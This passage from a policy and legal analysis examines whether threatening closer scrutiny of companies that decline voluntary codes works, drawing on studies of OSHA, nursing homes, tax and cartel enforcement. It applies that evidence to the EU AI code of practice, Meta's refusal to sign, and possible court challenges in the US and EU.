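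The company had paid only $25,000 in fines over seven years, or about $16 per citation, so the fines themselves can hardly explain the director's frustration. He objected to wasting money and effort that could have prevented injuries. Bardach and Kagan didn't check the details of his story. They add that an OSHA official might have replied that the agency covered almost five million workplaces, could not write a separate rule for each, and did not trust every inspector with the discretion to waive a rule.

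Bardach and Kagan interviewed officials and businesses extensively and concluded that flexible enforcement works better than legalistic enforcement. Interviews are a good way to learn why managers are angry, but they can't easily show whether angry managers run more dangerous factories.

A company that refuses to sign the AI code could end up in the safety director's position if officials treat the gap analysis as a checklist. For example, a developer that lets anyone download its model can't monitor what people do with it on their own computers. The AI Office could reasonably ask how the developer deals with that risk. But repeatedly asking why it doesn't follow a measure designed for a different kind of product would probably do more to cause resentment than to improve safety.

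A regulator can also lose access to information from companies, as happened in Australian coal mining. In 1996 four miners at the Gretley colliery in New South Wales broke into old, flooded workings and drowned. Under political pressure, the mines inspectorate moved away from advice and persuasion and took a much tougher approach to prosecution. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, interviewed 151 managers and workers at 13 mines, along with inspectors, executives and union officials. They found that dialogue with inspectors broke down, companies withheld information, and the new approach inhibited companies' own accident investigations.

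The industry's main complaint was that courts now imposed large penalties on companies that were not at fault. The Gretley defendants had relied on inaccurate plans from a government agency, but the court held that they should have done their own research.

Gunningham and Sinclair could not show that the mines became more dangerous, because the inspectorate had no reliable incident records from before the disaster. They also don't recommend returning to the old approach. Gunningham had earlier called it "negotiated non-compliance", and it came close to letting the industry control its regulator.

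The AI Office also relies on companies to volunteer information. But a few extra requests for information are much less threatening than the personal prosecution Australian mine managers faced after a fatal accident.

### The hidden costs of control

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested in a laboratory whether people give less when someone tries to control them. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give some to another, the principal, who received two points for each point given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either set a minimum or leave the agent free. When the minimum was 10 points, agents gave 17.5 on average, compared with 23 when they were left free. Most of the agents who gave less under the minimum said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

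The effect depended on how high the minimum was. A low minimum offended generous agents and got little from selfish ones, whereas a high one could force agents to give enough to make up for the lost goodwill. If companies react similarly, a mild threat might be the worst kind, because it could offend them without changing their conduct much.

The size of the effect is doubtful, however. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the versions with low and medium minimums four times, with 476 participants. They mostly found the effect too small to make control counterproductive.

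Whether control looks personal also matters. In a related experiment, *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* found that restrictions reduced goodwill less when they applied to everyone in advance than when the principal imposed them on a particular person. The Commission's warning formally covers any company that refuses, but so few leading developers have refused that Meta might reasonably feel singled out.

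A field experiment in Austria suggests that even friendly supervision can reduce compliance. Gangl, Torgler and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of supervision on tax compliance*, studied all 1,721 businesses that started in one tax district in 2011. The tax office supervised 93 of them. An auditor visited each one, explained the rules, handed over a pen, a pad and some candy, and said the office would check its tax file every month. The office deliberately left the others alone. Supervised businesses were 9 to 12 percentage points more likely to pay late, a large increase given that only about 13% of all the businesses paid late.

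This result is less certain than it looks because the tax office chose the 93 supervised businesses mostly from trades with a high risk of evasion. More than half were in the restaurant trade, compared with 4% of the others, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments. When Gangl and colleagues matched supervised businesses with similar unsupervised ones, the difference was about 13 points, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 23. Supervised businesses that paid late also seemed to owe less than other late payers, although most of those estimates could be due to chance.

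Gangl and colleagues think supervision crowded out the businesses' own willingness to pay. They also suggest a simpler explanation: supervised businesses may have learned that the penalties for late payment were mild, while the others remained unsure and paid on time to be safe. Similarly, an AI company that refused to sign and then received two easy requests might conclude that refusing had few consequences, and its competitors might conclude the same if they heard about it.

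The Norwegian audits described earlier had the opposite result, perhaps because inspectors told companies which violations to fix, while the Austrian auditor mainly announced that someone would be watching. Extra requests to an AI developer are therefore more likely to help if officials tell the company what they found and what to change.

### Trust and fair treatment in nursing homes

Australian nursing homes offer better evidence on how inspectors' behaviour affects compliance, because inspectors rated many homes twice. The federal government began taking over inspections from the states in 1987 and introduced 31 standards, covering areas such as health care, privacy and safety. Its teams inspected 410 homes and returned to 341 of them, usually after 18 to 20 months.

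Braithwaite and Makkai used these inspections in *Trust and Compliance* (1994) to test whether trusting companies makes them behave better or merely lets them take advantage. Homes improved after inspections in which managers felt officials had treated them as trustworthy. Braithwaite and Makkai recommend starting with trust and becoming tougher if a company abuses it, much as responsive regulation does. However, inspectors were more distrustful of homes that seemed at risk of slipping into poor care, and those homes might have improved less regardless of how inspectors treated them.

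Fair treatment in general did not clearly improve compliance. In *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) asked the homes' directors whether inspectors were consistent, impartial and respectful of directors' rights, and whether directors could get mistakes corrected and have a say. Directors who rated inspectors higher overall were much more satisfied with the inspection system, but their homes did not improve significantly more than others. The analysis covered only 192 homes, so it could have missed a modest effect.

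Of the five aspects, only having a say predicted improvement. Testing several aspects separately raises the chance that one will seem to matter by luck, although Makkai and Braithwaite had expected having a say to be the most important. Persuasive directors may instead have talked inspectors into giving them better ratings, but Makkai and Braithwaite doubt this because different inspectors who independently rated the same homes agreed closely.

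Praise was a stronger predictor. If a home's inspectors used praise one standard deviation more than average, the home met about 1.5 more of the 31 standards at the second inspection, after adjusting for its first ratings. Directors' expectations of punishment made no significant difference. Braithwaite and Makkai's *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), an earlier study of the 410 directors, found some evidence that they complied more when they expected inspectors to detect violations, but none that the likelihood or severity of punishment mattered. For AI, this suggests focusing on inspecting well and spending less effort on making the consequences sound frightening.

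The nursing homes also show that firm inspection doesn't have to damage relations. The government could cut off a home's funding, yet 84% of directors agreed that inspectors had shown no bias against them, and 71% agreed that inspectors had taken notice of what they said. In 42% of homes, the director accepted all 31 initial ratings. OSHA's programme in Maine, which relied on an explicit threat, also led to extensive cooperation.

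Companies seem to accept tough measures more easily when they can end them by fixing the problem. A New Jersey inspector told Makkai and Braithwaite that nursing homes rarely appealed against a ban on new admissions for this reason. By contrast, the head of an American nursing home association said that an owner who thought a fine unfair would take the money from residents' food out of spite. This is a useful warning that a company's resentment may harm the people a regulator wants to protect, though an industry lobbyist has an obvious reason to say it.

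For *The role of trust in nurturing compliance* (2004), Murphy surveyed 2,292 taxpayers accused of tax avoidance. Murphy argues that threats and legal coercion can fail to produce compliance, and that regulators also need to consider trust. It is hard to tell from such a survey whether distrust made people resist or being accused made them distrustful. Parker and Nielsen's survey also suggests that fairness works best alongside firmness.

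The AI Office could apply this by listening to the answers of a company that hasn't signed before demanding more, and by saying what evidence would end the extra questions. If signing is the only way to end them, the company has little control over its situation unless it gives up its lawful choice not to sign.

### The compliance trap

Fair procedure helps less when a company rejects the law's moral basis. *The “Compliance” Trap* (Parker, 2006) examined four cases that the Australian competition regulator brought against cartels, in which competitors fix prices or divide up customers. It drew on 83 interviews with lawyers, businesspeople and the regulator's staff. The fines were often too small to deter anyone. In one case, the cartel's estimated profits were more than 50 times the penalties.

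The regulator made up for weak fines with long investigations, bad publicity and public statements that cartels were morally wrong. This pressure got companies to settle. The freight company TNT agreed to pay A$6 million after one afternoon's meeting, where the regulator first suggested A$23 million. But TNT then said publicly that it had settled "purely for commercial reasons" and did not accept guilt.

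Robert Wilson, who ran a company that made electrical transformers, had known he was breaking the law and cooperated from the day the regulator contacted him. But he thought he had joined the cartels to save Australian jobs. When the regulator told the press that the cartel had pushed up electricity prices, he denied cheating his customers.

Moral pressure therefore made the weak penalties more effective, but businesses that did not consider cartels immoral saw it as an insult. They complained to ministers, who could weaken the regulator. In Parker's account, a regulator without political support must either go easy on companies or lose the power to be tough. It can't solve this problem by changing how its inspectors treat companies, because the businesses disagree with the law itself.

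Something like this happened in Australia. The government reappointed the regulator's chairman for three years and eight months instead of the usual five years. It also declined to reappoint his deputy and left the post vacant for three years. Complaints from large and small businesses led to a review that changed how the regulator made decisions and used publicity. Parker infers some of the political motives, but the pattern is consistent with her theory.

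The same evidence is also somewhat encouraging for tough regulators. Businesses complained loudly, but their conduct apparently improved, with lawyers reporting that their clients were doing more to prevent violations. The government also eventually accepted a proposal to make cartels a crime. However, Parker chose cases that both sides considered successful, and she had no count of undetected cartels. Her study is therefore stronger evidence that resentment can cause a regulator to lose political support than that it makes companies break the law more often.

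AI developers mostly accept that they should test dangerous models, and many have promised to do so without any threat. They disagree more about copyright. When xAI signed the safety chapter in July 2025, it called the code's copyright provisions an overreach. The compliance trap is therefore probably a greater danger for the copyright chapter than for the safety chapter.

### Three kinds of exit

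A company that dislikes the code can decline to sign it, keep its products out of the EU, or lobby against the rules. Successful lobbying may do the most damage, because it can weaken every company's duties.

These exits also have very different costs. In the earlier invented example, a company that refused to sign faced three extra inquiries a year, which cost it €15m in total. A company that makes more than €15m a year from its model in Europe would lose money by leaving to avoid them. Extra inquiries alone are therefore unlikely to drive a large developer out of Europe, but the duties themselves or a delayed release might cost enough to make it leave.

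Resentment doesn't always lead to exit. Google signed the code but said publicly that the code and the AI Act risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. The French developer Mistral supported a July 2025 call by European companies to delay parts of the Act, but still signed the code. None of the small companies that have dropped off the list of signatories is known to have left in protest.

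### Why Meta refused

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He also said it would hold back the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies trying to build businesses on them. In support, he cited the European companies that had asked for a delay.

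These objections concern the code's content, not the threat of closer scrutiny. Kaplan had already called a draft unworkable in February 2025, and the Commission published its guidelines, including the warning to companies that refuse to sign, on the same day as his post. The warning is therefore very unlikely to have caused Meta's opposition, though it evidently didn't overcome it.

Meta may have had reasons for refusing to sign other than those it stated. A company that wants fewer rules has an incentive to describe them as legally uncertain, and Meta had other disputes with the EU over privacy and competition. But its later acceptance of the EU's code on AI-generated content suggests that changing a code's requirements can sometimes persuade a company to accept it when more pressure would not.

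### Objections from Washington

The US government helps American companies resist foreign regulation, and few of the factories and nursing homes in earlier studies had such support. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. That month President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft AI code.

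The letter was about the code, but most of the American threats concerned other measures, including digital taxes, competition rules and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports over digital taxes and regulation in general. Scrapping the AI code would therefore probably not have ended the dispute. Dropping the warning to holdouts probably wouldn't have ended it either, since American officials also object to duties that apply to every company.

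This puts the AI Office close to Parker's trap. The office may be able to persuade a developer that its questions are fair, but it can't settle a dispute over whether Europe should regulate American technology companies at all. Washington could also cite pressure on the one prominent American holdout as unfair treatment, even if the requests were modest. So far, lobbying has not stopped the rules for AI models, since the Commission gained its enforcement powers on schedule in August 2026.

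### Products kept out of Europe

Companies had withheld AI products from the EU before the code existed, mostly because of other laws.

| Product | Main legal issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Privacy | Google delayed its EU release until July 2023, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information |
| Apple Intelligence | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law | Apple held it back from EU iPhones in 2024 and released it there in spring 2025 |
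| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Mainly privacy | Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold them, and excluded EU companies from its licence for Llama 4 in April 2025 |

Meta blamed the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment in general, so uncertainty about the AI Act may have contributed to its decision. But the code can't have caused any of these decisions, because the Commission published it only in July 2025. Better evidence would be a company that refused to sign and then, because of the extra scrutiny, kept a new model out of Europe while releasing it elsewhere. Even then, the company would have to comply with the AI Act whether or not it signed, so its refusal to sign might have had little to do with its decision to withhold the model.

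Threatening to leave is also easier than leaving. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Google and Apple eventually released the products they had withheld.

Withholding a model from the EU may not protect Europeans from it. People can copy the files of Meta's Llama models across borders whatever the licence says, and criminals are unlikely to obey it. If Meta kept a model off the EU market, Europe could still face some of its risks while the AI Office lost its main means of questioning the company about them.

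### What happened when Twitter left a code

Twitter, now X, is the closest European precedent for a large company leaving a voluntary code. It signed the EU's strengthened code on disinformation in June 2022, a few months before Elon Musk bought the company, and left in May 2023. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, responded on Twitter, "You can run but you can't hide." He pointed out that tackling disinformation would become a legal duty under the Digital Services Act that August. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, said that Twitter had chosen confrontation and that officials would scrutinise its compliance vigorously and urgently.

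X did face scrutiny after leaving the code, but so did platforms that had stayed. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the Commission questioned X, TikTok and Meta about illegal content and disinformation.

| Company | Disinformation code | Formal request for information | Formal proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Left in May 2023 | 12 October 2023 | 18 December 2023 |
| TikTok | Signatory | 19 October 2023 | 19 February 2024 |
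| Meta | Signatory | 19 October 2023 | 30 April 2024 |

X got its request a week before the other two companies, and faced formal proceedings two to four months before they did. Leaving the code may have contributed, since officials had publicly promised to watch the company closely. But Musk had also dismissed many of its staff and changed how it verified accounts, and either change could have attracted attention on its own. Three companies are too few to separate these explanations.

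The proceedings against X covered its efforts to counter manipulation, a subject closely related to the code. But the Commission fined X €120m in December 2025 for its misleading blue check marks, its inadequate database of advertisements and the barriers it put in the way of researchers. X could have committed all of these breaches of the Digital Services Act as a signatory. Leaving the code may have brought X closer attention, but the Commission did not fine it for leaving.

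X did not leave Europe, but American officials condemned the fine as an attack on American business. Later that month, the US trade representative's office threatened to retaliate against European service companies, naming Mistral among them, and the State Department barred Breton from entering the United States. The Commission had fined X under binding law, not for leaving a voluntary code, but it still faced a confrontation with the US government.

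## Could the threat be challenged in US courts?

A company that challenged this kind of threat in an American court could cite a strong but narrow precedent. In 1999 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down a national OSHA programme that made employers choose between cooperation and inspection, but it objected mainly to the way OSHA had introduced the programme. In 2007 the same court let another agency treat farms more leniently if they signed an agreement.

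An American AI code would be most vulnerable to a court challenge if it asked for more than the law requires and an agency, without first consulting the public, promised to inspect every company that refused to sign. As of December 2026, no federal AI arrangement clearly fits that description, largely because no agency seems to have a general power to inspect AI models.

### Why OSHA lost

In *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor* (1999), the US Chamber of Commerce and three trade associations challenged an OSHA programme in the D.C. Circuit. OSHA's main defence was that the programme was voluntary, because an employer would face no penalty for refusing to join.

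Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who wrote for the majority, looked at the practical effect instead. The Chamber argued that an inspection could be as onerous as a fine, and OSHA did not deny it. An earlier court had noted that thorough inspections often last several weeks and take up the time of the employees who escort the inspector. For the same reason, Ginsburg rejected OSHA's argument that employers had suffered no injury and so could not sue. An AI company could therefore challenge a threat before any inspector arrived if it could show that the scrutiny would be a real burden, which a short questionnaire probably wouldn't be.

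OSHA weakened its case by writing that it wanted to "leverage limited OSHA resources" by encouraging employers to adopt safety programmes. Ginsburg concluded that OSHA was deliberately using its power to inspect as pressure, and called the programme's voluntary form "but a veil for the threat it obscures". Economists since Harrington have recommended something close to this use of inspection power, so a regulator that explained its AI code in their terms might give its opponents evidence.

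The dispute was about the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. OSHA conceded that its directive was a rule but argued that it fell under the exceptions for procedural rules and general statements of policy.

A procedural rule may change how people deal with an agency, but not their rights or interests. Ginsburg thought OSHA would have had a creditable argument that its directive was procedural if it had only let employers inspect themselves in place of an equivalent government inspection. But participants also had to follow voluntary standards, industry practices and suppliers' safety recommendations that went beyond the law, so the directive was a substantive rule. This part of the reasoning matters most for AI, because a code that only repeats the law is of little use to a regulator.

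The second exception, for statements of policy, did not apply either. Such a statement announces an agency's tentative plans and leaves officials free to decide each case. OSHA had already decided to inspect every employer that refused, and it admitted that its field inspectors would have no discretion.

The court cancelled the directive but said OSHA could reissue it after taking comments. It did not decide whether the inspections would have violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. It also did not hold that an agency may never use inspections as leverage. Instead of reissuing the directive, OSHA turned to Site-Specific Targeting, which did not let employers opt out of inspections.

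Judge Laurence Silberman dissented only because he thought the employers had sued in the wrong court. Under the workplace safety law, challenges to a "standard" go straight to an appeals court, while challenges to a "regulation" start in a district court. The majority admitted neither label fitted well but chose "standard". Silberman pointed out that, under the court's precedent, a standard had to address a particular hazard, and OSHA's directive covered hazards in general. He agreed with the majority on everything else, so all three judges thought OSHA should have asked for comments.

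### Farms that signed with the EPA

The same court, the D.C. Circuit, reached a very different result in *Association of Irritated Residents v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). Large livestock farms emit ammonia and other pollutants, but the EPA couldn't tell which farms were breaking the law because nobody had a reliable way to measure a given farm's emissions. In 2005 it offered them all the same agreement. A farm would pay a small penalty without admitting a violation, help fund a two-year study of emissions, and let the EPA monitor it if asked. In return, the EPA would not sue over certain past and continuing violations during the study.

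The penalty was $200 to $1,000 per farm, and the study added about $2,500. Farming groups told the court that the ordinary penalty could reach $32,500 a day for each violation. According to Judge Judith Rogers, about 92% of the large operations signed up, slightly more than the share of employers that accepted OSHA's offer.

Neighbours of the farms sued, arguing that the agreements were really a rule, but lost by two votes to one. The majority relied on *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Judge David Sentelle, who had joined the majority against OSHA, wrote the opinion, and Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, joined it.

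The two schemes put pressure on companies in similar ways. Suppose an agency normally inspects 30% of companies. It could raise the rate to 60% for those that refuse a code, or lower it to zero for those that sign. Signing reduces a company's chance of inspection by 30 percentage points in both cases. American law treats the schemes differently, however, because the first imposes extra inspections on companies that refuse, whereas the second leaves their inspection rate unchanged.

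OSHA had also claimed that its programme left employers in the same position as before. But the court noted that OSHA might have searched some of the 12,500 workplaces without the programme, and that it didn't claim it would have searched all of them. The EPA had limited its freedom to act against farms that signed, but not against those that refused, so a farm that refused faced the same risk of a lawsuit as before.

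The EPA also set no new standard of conduct. The majority saw the agreement as a first step towards applying existing law, since farms would have to comply once the EPA could measure their emissions. OSHA, by contrast, had wanted safety programmes that no law required.

Rogers dissented, arguing that the EPA had made a rule for a whole industry and that Congress had not allowed the industry "to buy its way out of compliance". She also warned that developing the measurement methods could take five, twenty or even thirty years. The EPA had predicted that farms would comply about four years after the study began, but its inspector general reported in 2017 that the agency still had no reliable methods.

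The farm case is an attractive example for AI regulators, who also lack a reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is. An agency could delay enforcing a safety law against developers that helped pay for better tests. But this would require a law to enforce, and the United States has few federal duties specific to AI developers. The agency would also need to set a firm deadline, or companies could enjoy years of leniency in return for research that never led to enforcement.

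### Neutral reasons for choosing whom to inspect

The question that the court left open in 1999 dates back to *Marshall v. Barlow's*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. In 1975 an OSHA inspector asked to search the working areas of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business. The inspector told the owner, Bill Barlow, that nobody had complained about the business and that it had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, and the Supreme Court agreed with him.

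The Court made such warrants fairly easy to get. An agency doesn't need evidence that a business has broken the law. It can instead show that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of employees in different industries and how often it wants to inspect each area.

Refusing to sign a voluntary code does not fit easily into such a plan. A company could argue that the agency had singled it out for making a choice the law allowed. The agency could reply that it had first listed every developer above some level of computing power and then removed those whose safeguards it already understood. That reply would be stronger if a company could also get off the list by explaining its safeguards without signing. OSHA could have made a similar argument about its own list, but no court ruled on the point.

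*Barlow's* protects business premises, so it would matter most if inspectors wanted to enter a developer's offices or data centres to check whether someone could steal a model. Demands for documents are easier to justify. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency has generally needed to show only that it has authority to ask, that its demand is reasonably specific and that the information is relevant. The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining. In 2015 it refused to include hotels among these industries, so AI developers would have a fair argument that they shouldn't be included either.

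### When pressure becomes censorship

The First Amendment gives companies a separate argument, but only if the government is using pressure to control speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done about the titles. The Supreme Court held that the notices amounted to censorship, even though the commission could not punish anyone itself.

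The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. They considered how she had spoken, her power over the company, whether it had perceived a threat, and whether she had mentioned adverse consequences.

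Vullo allegedly offered leniency, as the EPA did. The difference between leniency and punishment, which protected the EPA in the farm case, therefore gives much less protection to an official trying to suppress a point of view.

Most measures in a typical safety code, such as protecting model weights or testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, would not raise this problem because they concern a company's conduct rather than its opinions. A code that told developers how their chatbots should discuss elections or immigration would be far more vulnerable to a legal challenge. Companies might also object to having to publish safety reports, or argue that releasing a model is itself speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but whether it protects model weights is unsettled.

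A dispute over retaliation is perhaps more likely. Suppose two developers with similar models refuse to sign a code, and only one publicly attacks the regulator. If the agency inspects both, it can say that it wants the missing information. The critic has a much stronger case if it is the only one inspected. An agency could reduce this risk by deciding what it will ask companies that refuse to sign before it knows who they are.

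### Four questions for an American code

The cases suggest four questions about any American AI code that comes with a threat of closer scrutiny.

1. *Does the agency have the power to inspect at all?* Without it, the threat is empty unless the agency uses some other power, such as its control over export licences or government contracts. A company could then argue that Congress gave the agency that power for a different purpose. Since 2024 courts have no longer deferred to agencies' readings of the laws that give them their powers.
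2. *Does the code ask for more than the law?* If it does, a court is more likely to treat it as a substantive rule. If it only offers one way to meet existing duties, the agency has a better chance of calling it procedural.
3. *Is the scrutiny automatic?* A promise to inspect every holdout leaves officials no discretion. A warning that they may do so is closer to a statement of policy. The wording isn't decisive, however, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000) that a document can be binding if officials treat it that way in practice.
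4. *Did the agency take public comments?* This would cure the defect that sank OSHA's programme, though the agency would still need legal authority for the rule and good reasons for it. A consultation by outside experts probably wouldn't count unless the agency published the proposal and answered the main comments itself.

OSHA's programme failed because it went beyond the law, made inspection automatic and skipped public comment. Changing any one of these would have given OSHA a better defence. A softer threat is probably the quickest way to avoid a lawsuit, but the weak response to OSHA's warning letters suggests that it would work less well. Taking public comment lets the agency keep a firm threat, but it can easily take a year or more, and by then AI developers may have replaced the models the code was written for.

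### Federal testing agreements

The main federal scheme for testing AI models began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directed officials to work with developers on a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to its most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft included a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web, but Trump rejected it in May.

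The signed order also states, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out, that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Yet legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because companies that refuse could face national security scrutiny and damage to their reputation. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) went further and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

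If that is right, the 1999 ruling would help a developer that objected, because the court gave more weight to practical effect than to the word "voluntary". The disclaimer would also help, because officials could not cite the order as authority for a licence. But the developer would have to prove that refusing had consequences. OSHA had put its threat in writing, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised its framework in August without publishing it. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote.

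Secrecy weakens the government's position because, under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally can't use a rule against somebody if it should have published the rule and didn't. But this doesn't protect a company that already knew the terms, as developers that helped to design the framework presumably did. The government could also argue that the framework concerns military or foreign affairs, which the Act exempts from its public comment requirement. That argument would be stronger for tests of cyberattack capabilities than for a general safety review.

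The incentives may even be the opposite of OSHA's. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that companies that take part may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results. A developer that expected more questions if it joined than if it refused could hardly argue that the government was using inspections to make it join.

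The White House accord on audits and internal controls, which six companies signed in September, would be even harder to challenge. It also commits each company to having a board committee review the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

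The accord's commitments therefore go beyond federal law, but it contains no threat of inspection. The Supreme Court has also held that the President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company could not use the Act to challenge the President's role in the accord. The company would have to wait until an agency acted, for example by refusing contracts to developers that had not signed.

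| Scheme | Power to inspect | Asks more than the law | Scrutiny automatic for refusing | Public comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA's programme | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EPA's farm agreements | Yes | No, according to the majority | No | Yes |
| Federal testing framework | No general power | Yes | No known rule | None known |
| White House accord | No | Yes | No | No |

### The bills before Congress

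Three bills would give the government the powers it lacks. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills as they stood on 4 December, when none had become law.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would set binding safety standards and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Under either bill, a developer could not avoid the main requirements by refusing to sign a code, so the argument that won in 1999 would matter much less. Courts would be more likely to hear constitutional challenges or disputes about how the regulator had used its powers.

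*Marshall v. Barlow's* would be especially relevant to the SAFE AI Act. Evaluators who work inside a company every day see far more than an inspector who visits once. A developer that did not consent could demand a warrant. The regulator would have a good answer to that demand if it placed evaluators in every company above a fixed threshold, but a weaker one if it chose companies based on how cooperative they had been. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, leaving the regulator time to write neutral criteria and take comments on them.

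The FRONTIER Act is the most likely of the three to produce another case like OSHA's. In July its sponsors proposed audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, with requirements that depended on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised version has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify companies' safety.

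A regulator in that position would be tempted to write a voluntary code. Because the bill sets no binding standards, almost anything specific in the code would go beyond the law. If the regulator then announced that it would fully evaluate every developer that refused to sign and mostly spare those that signed, it would be repeating what OSHA did in 1997. It could still say that it might look more closely at companies whose safeguards it didn't understand. The regulator would be wise to publish the code as a proposed rule before promising anything firmer.

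## Could the threat be challenged in EU courts?

The EU courts probably wouldn't strike down the warning to companies that refuse to sign, because it appears in non-binding guidelines. A company would have a better chance of challenging an individual demand for information, especially a vague or repetitive one. The most useful precedent is a 2016 ruling in which the Court of Justice cancelled demands sent to cement makers because the Commission had not properly explained what it was looking for. No company is known to have brought such a case over AI.

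### Is the code optional in name only?

Soon after the code appeared, the law firm William Fry warned in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of a "two-tier system" in which signatories would get a year of leniency while companies that refused faced legal risk immediately. The firm thought this cast doubt on whether the code was voluntary. The leniency made little difference and has since ended, but companies that refuse must still prove that their own measures meet the same standards, as the firm also pointed out. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, called the code the only existing safe harbour.

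The European Commission replies that companies' duties come from the AI Act, and that the code neither adds to them nor extends them.

For example, the code gives signatories 14 days to answer requests for information from companies that build on their models, according to William Fry. The Act doesn't specify a number of days. A company that hadn't signed and took 20 days would miss the code's deadline without necessarily breaking the law. The Commission's reply is sound as long as the AI Office accepts this. If officials applied the 14-day limit to everyone, they would be enforcing the code as law against companies that had lawfully declined to sign it.

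### What the code does in law

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act let a company use the code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard brings a *presumption of conformity*. This means the company is assumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. According to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" under the code's own terms.

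If thieves stole a model from a company that had taken every security measure in the code, the company could cite the code as evidence that its protection was adequate. The Commission could still examine the case and disagree. That would be awkward, since both the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

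Until July 2026, Article 56 also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act didn't define the effect of this. On the most far-reaching reading, the code would have become the only way to show compliance, even for companies that hadn't signed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed the power from 27 July. According to its preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so they don't need such formal approval. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate, and must take the AI Board's opinion into account.

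The change helps the Commission answer the charge that the code is secretly compulsory, because it can no longer impose the code on companies that refuse to sign. But it also helps those companies, because if the EU's own legislature says the code has little legal effect, the Commission will find it harder to justify serious consequences for refusing.

### What a company can challenge

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul an EU act that changes the company's legal position. The company has two months to file from the day it is notified of the act, plus ten days to allow for its distance from the court. Either side can appeal the ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law.

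The Commission's guidelines almost certainly fall outside this rule. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), Belgium tried to annul a Commission recommendation on protecting online gamblers. Advocate General Bobek, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, had proposed a test based on whether recipients could reasonably infer that they were expected to comply. The Court kept to a stricter test, under which an act can be challenged only if it was meant to have binding legal effects, and Belgium lost. An American court had considered the practical pressure behind OSHA's supposedly voluntary programme, but such pressure isn't enough under the EU test.

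*Fédération bancaire française* (2021) concerned European Banking Authority guidelines. National regulators had to follow them or explain why they wouldn't. The Court of Justice held that this duty to explain did not make the guidelines binding. By the same reasoning, a company would struggle to argue that the suggested gap analysis makes the code binding.

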